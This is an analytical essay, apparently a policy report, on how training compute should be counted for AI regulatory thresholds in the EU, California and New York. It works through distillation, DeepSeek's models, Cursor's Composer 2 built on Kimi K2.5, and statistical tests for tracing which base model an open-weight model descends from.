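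A fixed discount such as tenfold would often be wrong, because the saving depends on how good the teacher is and how long the student trains, and a student close to the legal threshold has often trained for a long time. Busbridge and colleagues found that students eventually got worse as their teachers improved, because a small model couldn't imitate a much stronger one. They also found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own error. Two equally good teachers should therefore produce equally good students, even if one took three times as much compute to train.

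Their results also suggest a limit on how much a company could gain by training a teacher for a single student. For students above about 10 billion parameters and total budgets above about 10^25 FLOP, the best results came from splitting the compute roughly equally between training the teacher, running it and training the student. The EU's rule would count all of this except the third used to train the teacher, so a company using this split could use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP before its count reached 10^25. It could leave more uncounted by using a larger share to train the teacher, but the student would be worse for the same total.

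That limit is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and it applies to distillation during pre-training, where success is measured by how well the student predicts ordinary web text. It is weak evidence about fine-tuning a student on a few billion tokens of worked solutions, as DeepSeek did. In that case, most of the student's gain may come from the teacher's reinforcement learning, and the student needs very little compute to benefit from it.

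### Which DeepSeek model taught which?

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with two DeepSeek models. They report that DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling its more powerful reasoning model, R1, and that the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

The name V3 covers both the base model that came out of pre-training and the assistant that DeepSeek made by training that base further. This explains how the R1 line could both start from V3 and help train it. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the base to make its first reasoning models. If Casper and colleagues are right, it then used one of those models to write training examples for the assistant. The teacher must have been an internal version, since DeepSeek released V3 in late 2024 and R1 only in early 2025.

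1. Pre-training produced the V3 base.
2. Reinforcement learning on that base produced an internal R1 model.
3. The internal R1 model wrote examples, and DeepSeek trained the V3 base on them, along with other data, to make the finished V3.

So the finished V3 has the base's weights but none of the weights from R1's reinforcement learning. If the base's pre-training took 100 units of compute, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much, or 20 units, by Epoch AI's estimate. The total for V3 is then 120 units, plus the compute used to write the examples and train on them. Adding the teacher's 120 units to V3's own 100 would give 220, because it would count the same pre-training twice.

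If the internal teacher needed about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, leaving it out understated V3's compute by roughly a sixth. That omission is significant, but too small to support the claim by Casper and colleagues that it made the project look "far less costly" than it was. Failed runs and earlier research may have cost more than the teacher, but they are unrelated to distillation.

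The Commission's rule would divide the compute in almost the same way. It would count the compute used to train the base, because V3 builds on its weights, and the compute used to generate the examples, if DeepSeek kept them private. It would leave out the 20 units of reinforcement learning. Those units are a small share of the compute but may account for much of V3's improvement in reasoning, so even a complete total would understate their importance.

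### Open and paid teachers

An open teacher model is free to download, but the developer still has to run it. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to run it but exempt the compute used to train it, as they do for other open resources. The Commission reaches the same result if the generated data stays private.

This treats two uses of the same download differently. The downloader in the earlier example exceeds the EU threshold by adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP to an open base model of 8 × 10^24. If it instead used the same amount of compute to run that model as a teacher and train a new student model, its total would be 4 × 10^24.

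Treating fine-tuning and distillation differently is partly justified. A company that starts from a model's weights gets everything the original training achieved, while a student model learns only what appears in the teacher's outputs, so it will usually be weaker for the same added compute. This is a reason to give the teacher's compute less weight, but not to ignore it. The present rule ignores it, which gives a company near the threshold a reason to distil instead of fine-tuning.

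When a developer pays to use a closed teacher model, Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate the compute from the price. At Pistillo and Villalobos's rate, $1 million buys at most about 10^24 FLOP, unless the seller is making a loss. The true figure is probably lower, since the price also has to cover staff, profit and the cost of training the teacher. The estimate could easily be off several-fold, which makes the Commission's 30% margin hard to meet honestly.

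Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because a developer can always prove what it paid. The cost threshold works quite well for paid teachers, since the price already includes a small contribution to the teacher's training. Their compute rule is less even, because it can give identical students different totals. A company that distils its own teacher counts all 3 × 10^25 FLOP of the teacher's training, while a competitor that buys the same answers from that company counts only the compute for the queries.

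### A teacher that never leaves the company

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains an "Incognito" teacher above the threshold, keeps it off the market, and sells only a student below the threshold. In the running example, the company would keep its 3 × 10^25 FLOP teacher private and release a student whose total under the EU rules is 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The AI Act's duties for models generally begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market, so the company might argue that a teacher it never releases doesn't trigger them. Recital 97's exemption for some models used only internally wouldn't help the company, because under the recital models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and a teacher trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission could cite the same wording to argue that the duties apply even without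 a release. The company could reply that a recital creates no duties of its own, and that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If the company won that argument, the Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model, provided it knew that the student's capabilities were high enough.

New York's law is clearer than the EU's about a secret teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training such a model makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases the model. If the company also has more than $500 million in revenue, it must manage the catastrophic risks of using such models internally and send the state summaries of its assessments, normally every three months. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student, because the student isn't a frontier model. The state would therefore learn about the teacher,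 but perhaps not about the student that the public can use.

Both systems depend on someone finding out that the teacher exists. Pistillo and Villalobos make the same point about the Incognito model, which works only if regulators don't check for undeployed models. The economics are somewhat reassuring, because training a large teacher for one student is wasteful. A company is more likely to use a large unreleased model for many things, including teaching several smaller models that it sells.

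### One teacher with many students

If the 3 × 10^25 teacher trains ten students like the one in the table, a rule that counts the teacher's compute must specify how much of it to count toward each student.

| Treatment of the teacher's training | Total for each student | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in full for each student | 3.65 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Divided among five students | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
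| Divided among ten students | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Reported but not added | 6.5 × 10^24 | No, unless the teacher's status counts |

Dividing the compute among the students makes little sense for a capability threshold, though it is normal in cost accounting, where the shares have to add up to what the company spent. Each student is equally capable whether the company makes five or ten, but making ten brings all of them under the threshold. The company also doesn't know how many students it will eventually make. Its first student would start at 3.65 × 10^25 and drop below the threshold as the company made more, even though the student itself hadn't changed.

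Counting the teacher in full each time avoids this. The double counting is harmless as long as nobody adds the students' totals together to estimate the company's total compute use. The same goes for generated data, which a company can store and reuse. If all ten students train on the same private dataset, the Commission's rule is most naturally read as requiring each of them to count the full 5 × 10^24 FLOP. But the full count still has the problem that a weaker teacher's student can go over the threshold when the teacher doesn't.

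It seems better to report the teacher's compute than to add it to the student's total. The developer would name each teacher, give or estimate its training compute, and say how much generated data the student used. If a teacher was over the threshold, and the student's training and data generation together used more than some minimum amount of compute, the student would need a capability test before release. The minimum would have to be well below New York's $5 million to cover models that learn from written answers. A minimum of 10^23 FLOP, or about $100,000, would barely include the student that trained on 10 billion tokens of selected solutions, and would leave out most hobbyists.

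This would produce many near-identical reports from companies that sell families of distilled models. Casper and colleagues mention that rules could apply to developers or "model families" instead of individual models, but they don't work out how. For students of a single teacher, one shared report with a short test of each student would probably be enough.

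## What do the rules say about a real model built on open weights?

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a widely used AI tool for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor has said roughly what share of the compute came from the base model, and Moonshot has published enough information to convert that share into FLOP.

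The best estimate is that Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, of which Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25. Both figures are above the EU's 10^25 threshold and well below California's 10^26, so the full count and the own-compute count put the model on the same side of each threshold. But the margin over the EU threshold is small enough that a plausible mistake about the base model would put the two counts on opposite sides of it.

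### How the base model came to light

Cursor's launch announcement on 19 March didn't mention Kimi. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn found the connection within hours. Fynn used a proxy server to read the Cursor tool's outgoing requests, one of which contained a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

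Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then confirmed that Kimi was the base model. He said it accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used the model through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

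The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) has since named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explained that Cursor picked it after testing several open models, including DeepSeek V3.2. The report describes the training in detail, but its main text doesn't give the total compute in FLOP.

### Estimating the base compute

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, but it uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so P in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D should be 32 billion. Using all 1.04 trillion would overstate the compute more than thirtyfold and put the base model above 10^26.

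Moonshot trained the model in two long runs, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The company first trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens of text. It then resumed from a checkpoint near the end of that run and trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

One run: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Both runs: 2 × (2.9 × 10^24) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

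A shorter stage on long documents and videos adds about 2%, which brings B to roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Moonshot also fine-tuned K2.5 and applied reinforcement learning, and it doesn't give the compute for either. That compute belongs in B too, since the published checkpoint had already been through both stages and Cursor says it started from the open checkpoint. The two stages would have to add about 70% to the pre-training compute for K2.5 itself to reach 10^25.

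The name K2.5 suggests a small update to K2, so people could easily miss the second run. Counting only K2's training would put B at about 3 × 10^24, half the better estimate.

### Estimating what Cursor added

If a quarter of the total compute came from the base, Cursor's added compute, M, is three times B. The table shows how the result depends on which of Moonshot's runs count toward B and which Cursor included in the quarter it attributed to the base.

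| Assumption | B | M | B + M | Is M over 10^25? | Is B + M over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs count, and Cursor's quarter covers both | 6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Both runs count, but Cursor's quarter covers only one | 6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Only K2's run counts | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

The third row is wrong about the base model, since the second run did happen. The second row is possible, because Robinson didn't explain what "the base" covered, but the first is more likely. A chart on Cursor's *Composer* product page, which describes the later Composer 2.5, lists Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training as separate parts of the total. If Cursor used the same method in March, its one-quarter figure covered both runs.

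"About a quarter" is also imprecise. With B at 6 × 10^24, M falls below 10^25 only if the base's share was more than 37.5%, well above a quarter. In the third row, a share above 30% would bring even the full count below the threshold.

A bigger uncertainty is that Cursor may not have measured the share in FLOP. It trained on Nvidia's B300 chips with low-precision number formats, which let a chip do more operations per second, but reinforcement learning often leaves chips idle. A quarter of the chip-hours or of the money could therefore be noticeably more or less than a quarter of the operations.

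### The EU's count and the one-third test

The European Commission's guidelines add the compute used to train reused weights, so Composer 2 is over 10^25 in every row of the table. In the last row, the excess is within the 30% error that the Commission tolerates, but in the first row it is larger than that.

Cursor also easily passes the one-third test for modifiers. An M of 3B is nine times the amount that normally makes a modifier the provider of a new model, and even the second row of the table gives 1.5B. Moonshot would remain the provider of K2.5, which is apparently below 10^25, so the systemic-risk duties would begin with Composer 2. This case avoids the gap in responsibility that a smaller modification can create.

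However, Cursor would need Fireworks' records to calculate M. Fireworks ran the model to generate attempts at coding tasks for reinforcement learning, while Cursor updated the parameters. The Commission counts compute used to generate private training data, whoever owns the chips, so Cursor's total should include the compute Fireworks used to generate those attempts.

It is unclear whether Robinson's figure includes the compute used to generate tokens for reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Even if all of M were reinforcement learning, excluding generation would lower it by only about a quarter, to 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.25 times B, provided that Cursor trained once on each token it generated. The guidelines don't make clear whether the one-third test includes generation, but the result for Composer 2 would be the same either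 way.

### Is a coding model general-purpose?

In the EU, only general-purpose models can be models with systemic risk. The Commission would normally treat Composer 2 as general-purpose, because it generates language and its training took more than a hundred times the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is too narrow for the category, like a model that only transcribes speech. According to The Decoder, Sanger said that Cursor trained Composer 2 only on code data and added, "It won't be able to write poems."

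Sanger's description fits the training Cursor added better than it fits the finished model. The base had already learned from about 30 trillion tokens of text and images. In its launch post, Kimi promotes K2.5 for building financial models and writing 10,000-word papers. Cursor's further training may have weakened some of these abilities but is unlikely to have erased them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also calls Cursor's data "code-dominated", which is a weaker claim than Sanger's.

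Software work is itself fairly broad. Composer 2 can search the web and run commands on a computer, and Cursor lists answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among its common uses. The AI Act's definition depends on the range of tasks a model can perform competently, regardless of how the company markets it. By that definition, Composer 2 looks general-purpose. Testing it on work unrelated to software, such as taxes and poems, would give better evidence than Cursor's marketing.

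If Composer 2 is general-purpose, Cursor could still try to persuade the Commission that the model lacks the high-impact capabilities that the law presumes above 10^25. That would be difficult to argue for coding, given Cursor's own results. On CursorBench, the company's private test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both leading models at the time. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0.

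The gain over K2.5 looks much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software problems. Composer 2 scored 73.7. K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it with Cursor's own tools, but Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5. Cursor trained Composer 2 to work with those tools on the kinds of tasks its customers bring, so some of the added compute probably improved the model's fit to the product rather than its general ability. The total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore be a better guide to Composer 2's coding ability than to its knowledge of, say, biology.

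These estimates, which come from public statements, suggest that a company in Cursor's position would have had good reason to do the calculation before training began. They don't establish that Cursor had any particular duty or failed to meet one. Cursor may have better figures, and may have notified the Commission or contested the presumption.

### California's threshold

California's threshold is 10^26 operations, about four times the best estimate for Composer 2. The model is therefore not a frontier model under SB 53, whether or not Cursor "used" the computing power behind the base. With M at three times B, the total would reach the threshold only if the base had taken 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is more than any plausible reading of Moonshot's figures gives. New York and South Korea use the same threshold, so the model falls below theirs too.

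### Were the weights free?

Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to create open resources that a developer gets for free. But Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a paid host and under a commercial agreement, so it is less clear that the exemption applies.

Cursor might have paid for two different things. The first is the use of Fireworks' chips and software. The compute for that belongs in M, as outsourced work does under Casper and colleagues' principles, but paying for it doesn't make the weights any less open. The second is permission to use the weights. Moonshot published K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, and VentureBeat says the modified terms permit commercial use. But The Decoder reports that Cursor got its commercial licence through Fireworks, so Cursor may have paid partly for the model itself.

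Taken literally, "for free" would then exclude K2.5 from the exemption, and the full B would count. The partnership could also make the full B count, because Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Moonshot's statement leaves unclear whether Moonshot was one of the partners. If it was, its training compute would count as part of the joint project. If the agreement was only between Cursor and Fireworks, it would add only the compute that Fireworks supplied.

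The reasons behind the exemption support the opposite conclusion. One is that an open model's abilities are already widely available, and K2.5's remain so whether or not one customer signs a contract. A rule that depended on payment would also be easy to exploit. A company could download the same file instead of paying for a licence, cut its compute count by 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and still train an identical model.

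A better question is whether the public could get the same weights without paying. For Composer 2 the answer appears to be yes, since *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) describes K2.5 as "an open base model". The answer would be no if a partner had supplied an unpublished checkpoint, or one with extra training that nobody else could download.

Casper and colleagues' other reason, that records of open models are incomplete, is weak here because Moonshot published the number of active parameters and the approximate number of tokens. Cursor evidently also had its own estimate of B, since it couldn't have given a ratio without one.

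On the best estimate, the exemption changes nothing, because M alone is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it matters if M was only 9 × 10^24. However, Casper and colleagues would also count experiments, which the EU mostly leaves out. Cursor tested its continued pre-training on a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder, at three levels of compute, and followed each with supervised fine-tuning and a run of reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't say how much compute these tests took. If they and other experiments took more than 10^24 FLOP in total, adding them would bring the lower estimate of M above 10^25, even without counting any of Moonshot's compute.

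### Composer 2.5 and the model after it

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*. It uses the same K2.5 checkpoint, but Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the base is the other 15%:

B + M ≈ (6 × 10^24) / 0.15 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP

M ≈ 0.85 × (4 × 10^25) = 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

If Cursor's 15% covers only one of Moonshot's runs, M is still about 1.7 × 10^25. Composer 2.5 is therefore above the EU threshold and below California's under both counting rules, whichever assumption is right. As a modifier uses more compute on the same base, the base makes up less of the total, so the choice of counting rule matters less.

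The 85% may not include everything the EU would count. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. One such task is rebuilding a feature that a model has deleted from a working program. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor didn't disclose which model generated the tasks. If Cursor kept the tasks private, the compute used to create them should be in the total, although it was probably small compared with the training compute.

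In the same announcement, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^26 with the lower estimate of B. Both figures are over the California and EU thresholds. Because the new model is trained from scratch, its B would be zero and the two counts would be equal.

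It isn't clear whether that model has come out. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes it as the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Neither company appears to have identified it as the one announced in May, and in early December Cursor's product page still described the larger model as in training.

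SpaceX bought Cursor in August, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports, and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Because of the purchase, SpaceX's revenue now counts toward the $500 million threshold for California's heavier duties, and it is far above that threshold. If the larger model crosses 10^26, those duties would apply to its developer from the start.

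## Can anyone establish what compute went into an open model?

Outsiders could estimate the compute behind Composer 2 only because a developer spotted the base model's name in network traffic and Moonshot had published that model's size and token count. For another model, a regulator may have to find out which earlier models it descends from, how much compute went into each of them, and whether the developer's account is true.

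Researchers can now tell fairly reliably whether one model was derived from another if they have the weights of both. It is harder to establish how much compute was used, because none of their tests measures it. But developers of the largest open models often publish enough information for a rough estimate, which is usually enough to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold.

### How complete the public records are

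Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, where a developer can describe a model in a "model card" and name its parent model in a metadata field. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Fine-tuned models tended to have shorter cards than their parents.

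*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) gives a much worse figure: over 60% of models lack any card. The difference may come from how a missing card is defined. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found no card for about 36% of 800,000 models, and reached 60% only by adding models whose cards contained nothing useful about the models' origins.

Even informative cards often name only the original base model, not the immediate parent. From a manual check of 500 cards, the 2024 study estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the parent, so about a fifth of all the models had a card that did. When several developers modify a model in turn, a card that names only the original base leaves out whatever compute the developers in between added.

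About 30% of models name a base in their metadata, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). That figure doesn't show how complete the records are, since a model trained from scratch has no base to name. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It tested a simple program that searched the text of model cards for model names, using about 2,000 cases in which the base was known. The names the program found included the correct base in 54% of cases. The metadata field that names the base had been removed, so a real user would probably do better.

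*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 40% of those who publish models and 45% of those who use them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's lineage. Both groups mostly relied on metadata and reputation, rather than technical tests, to verify a base model.

### Testing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from separate random numbers.

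Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's output. Two models trained separately therefore have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model inherits the order of its base. The test has four steps:

1. Pair each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the best overall set of pairs.
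2. Measure how closely the pairs follow the original order.
3. Calculate the p-value, the probability of so close a match if the models were independent.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The p-values are exact as long as one of the two models was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. Training both models on the same data doesn't cause false alarms.

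Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training, or 37.5% of the amount used for its ancestor, Llama 2. The test still detected the relationship, even though that share is above the one-third threshold at which the European Commission normally treats a modifier as a new provider.

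A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after training. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to handle this. It pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, each time using a different one of two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated all the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones. It also works on models with different architectures, and it still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

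These tests need a lot of data and some expertise. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a few hundred megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with 37 known bases in about two minutes. In a trial with eight candidate bases, it picked the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. But the trial was small. If the cases were independent, zero errors would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3% and a miss rate of about 20%. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

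### Merged models

Merging combines the weights of several models, usually by something close to a weighted average. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights and x₁, x₂ and so on are the same samples from its possible parents, then:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool finds the α's that fit best. For one merge of three models, the developer had published α's of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parent models were almost identical.

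The method works only if somebody supplies the right list of possible parents. When the list for another model included its grandparents but not its true parent, the tool assigned 44% to one grandparent. Even a correct recipe doesn't give shares of compute. A parent that contributes 30% of the average may have taken far more compute to train than the others, and the Commission's wording doesn't scale that parent's compute down to 30%.

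### Testing the answers

If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can test only the model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its supposed parent the same short random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then compare the suspect with several unrelated models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the others, they conclude that it is derived from that parent.

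They tried this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95% of the pairs of models it flagged as related were related, and it found 80 to 90% of all the related pairs. Heavy retraining can make the test miss a relationship, because the new model's answers become less like its parent's.

How a company presents its model can also affect the result. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found that Nikolić and colleagues' test and three others did about as well as chance when the original was a raw base model and many of the suspect models were chat assistants. Nikolić and colleagues' test did very well again when they used raw prompts for both.

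Zhang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions instead. They choose 40 that the original model consistently gets wrong and that unrelated models seldom get wrong in the same way, as a teacher might detect copying from shared mistakes. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 88% of the related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a regulator that compared one suspect with 100 unrelated base models would get one false match on average. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the test as the sole basis for enforcement.

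The tests that compare answers also count distilled models as related, so a match doesn't show whether the developer reused the original model's weights or only trained on its answers. This matters for counting compute because the EU includes the original model's training in the first case but not in the second. The weight tests don't detect distillation, because a student model starts from its own random weights. A regulator with access to the weights could use both kinds of test, and if the answers matched but the weights didn't, distillation would be a likely explanation.

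*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger statistical evidence. Language models tend to assign higher probability to text from late in their training. If a suspect model's probabilities rise with the order in which the original developer used its training texts, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. But the tester needs the original training data and its order, and only 7% of models on Hugging Face even name their training datasets in the metadata.

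Most of these experiments involve ordinary modifications. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested models whose developers had deliberately changed the models' answers to avoid detection.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, a lineage test led to an international dispute over Pangu Pro MoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters that Huawei had just released. A group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis online claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba.

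In that analysis, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely each layer's attention weights, which help determine how much each token influences the processing of others, were spread around their average. They then compared how the spread changed from layer to layer in twelve models. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, while most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7. They argued that Huawei had converted Qwen into a mixture-of-experts model and trained it further.

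There was also a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, The Decoder reported. The lab also said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights.

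The 0.927 correlation is evidence of shared weights, but it isn't proof. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues regard as natural variation among models with the same training methods and infrastructure. If so, two models can reach 0.9 without one being built from the other. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated pairs get that close. A test that matched individual units, like Zhu and colleagues', would be more convincing, although it might need adapting to the mixture-of-experts design. Huawei's training logs would also help.

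HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute, which was one reason they built a public tool.

The answer probably wouldn't have put the model over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Yoon and colleagues report that Huawei's documentation gives 13 trillion training tokens. Even if Pangu used all 72 billion parameters for every token, which a mixture-of-experts model doesn't, that training would have taken about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would reach 10^25 only if Alibaba had trained its 14-billion-parameter model on about 52 trillion tokens. The highest token count on the Commission's list of example models is 36 trillion.

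### Estimating the amount

Anyone can count the parameters (P) of an open-weight model, so estimating its training compute (C) with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D requires only one figure from the developer, the number of training tokens (D). For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, a detailed calculation that allows for the extra work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

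The token count used to estimate compute has to include repeats. One model on the European Commission's list had 61 billion tokens of training data, but its developer trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. An outsider who knew only the size of the dataset would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

Chip-hours give a less precise estimate of training compute, because the estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60%, so estimates from the same number of chip-hours could differ by as much as threefold.

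They also compared estimates based on chips with estimates based on parameters for 23 models whose developers had published enough information to make both. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so two reasonable methods can disagree by more than the 30% that the Commission allows.

Some compute leaves no trace in the published figures:

- **Reinforcement learning.** An estimate would need the number and length of the answers the model generated, as well as the number of tokens used to update it. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies that had released reasoning models by early 2025, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training.
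- **Generated data.** An outsider would have to know which model wrote the data and how much the developer discarded.
- **Restarts.** If a developer abandons part of a run and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, the token count may cover only the training that led to the final model, while the chip-hours cover everything.

Under the EU's rules, abandoned training probably doesn't count unless it contributed to the model's capabilities, so a restart mainly makes an estimate from chip-hours too high. Reinforcement learning and generating data that is kept private both count, so leaving them out makes an estimate too low. For the open base in earlier examples, the formula based on parameters and tokens gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If its developer also did reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, the true figure would be 9.6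 × 10^24. An estimate from parameters and tokens is therefore better treated as a minimum.

### When a 30% error matters

Under the Commission's 30% margin, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true value just above 10^25. In general, if E is the estimate and T the threshold, the error can change the result only when:

T / 1.3 < E < T / 0.7

For T = 10^25, that range runs from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. If the estimates are accurate to within the margin, a model estimated at 5 × 10^24 is below the threshold and one estimated at 2 × 10^25 is above it.

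The 30% margin is for honest uncertainty. A provider that thinks 1.1 × 10^25 is the most likely figure shouldn't report 9 × 10^24 just because that number is also within the margin.

A modifier can measure its own compute, M, so it has more room for error about the base than about the total. The table shows how far the true base compute could exceed the estimate before the estimated total was more than 30% too low, assuming the modifier knows M exactly.

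| Base's share of the estimated total | Error in B that makes the total 30% too low |
|---|---|
| 90% | 33% |
| Two-thirds | 45% |
| Half | 60% |
| A quarter | 120% |

When the base accounts for a quarter of the total, its true compute could be twice the estimate and the total would still be within the margin. Modifiers that do more training can therefore rely on a rougher estimate of the base's compute.

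### Do poor records justify leaving the base out?

Casper and colleagues would exempt open models partly because the models' records are often inconsistent. The studies of Hugging Face support that claim about records. But they cover nearly two million models, fewer than 8% of which had received even one "like" from a user, and threshold cases depend on a much smaller group.

A base model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP adds less than a tenth of the EU threshold to a model's total. At Pistillo and Villalobos's rough price for compute, training a larger base costs at least $1 million. A model with 11 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 10^24 FLOP. Companies that spend this much have records of their compute, and some of them publish the details. The developers of Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 released technical reports that outsiders have used to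 estimate training compute.

Three examples don't show that large open base models are generally well documented, and Erben and colleagues say it is unusual for developers to report training compute. Records are also weakest for reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of the total. These gaps are reasons to expect a margin of error, but they don't justify entering zero for a base model that plainly took several times 10^24 FLOP.

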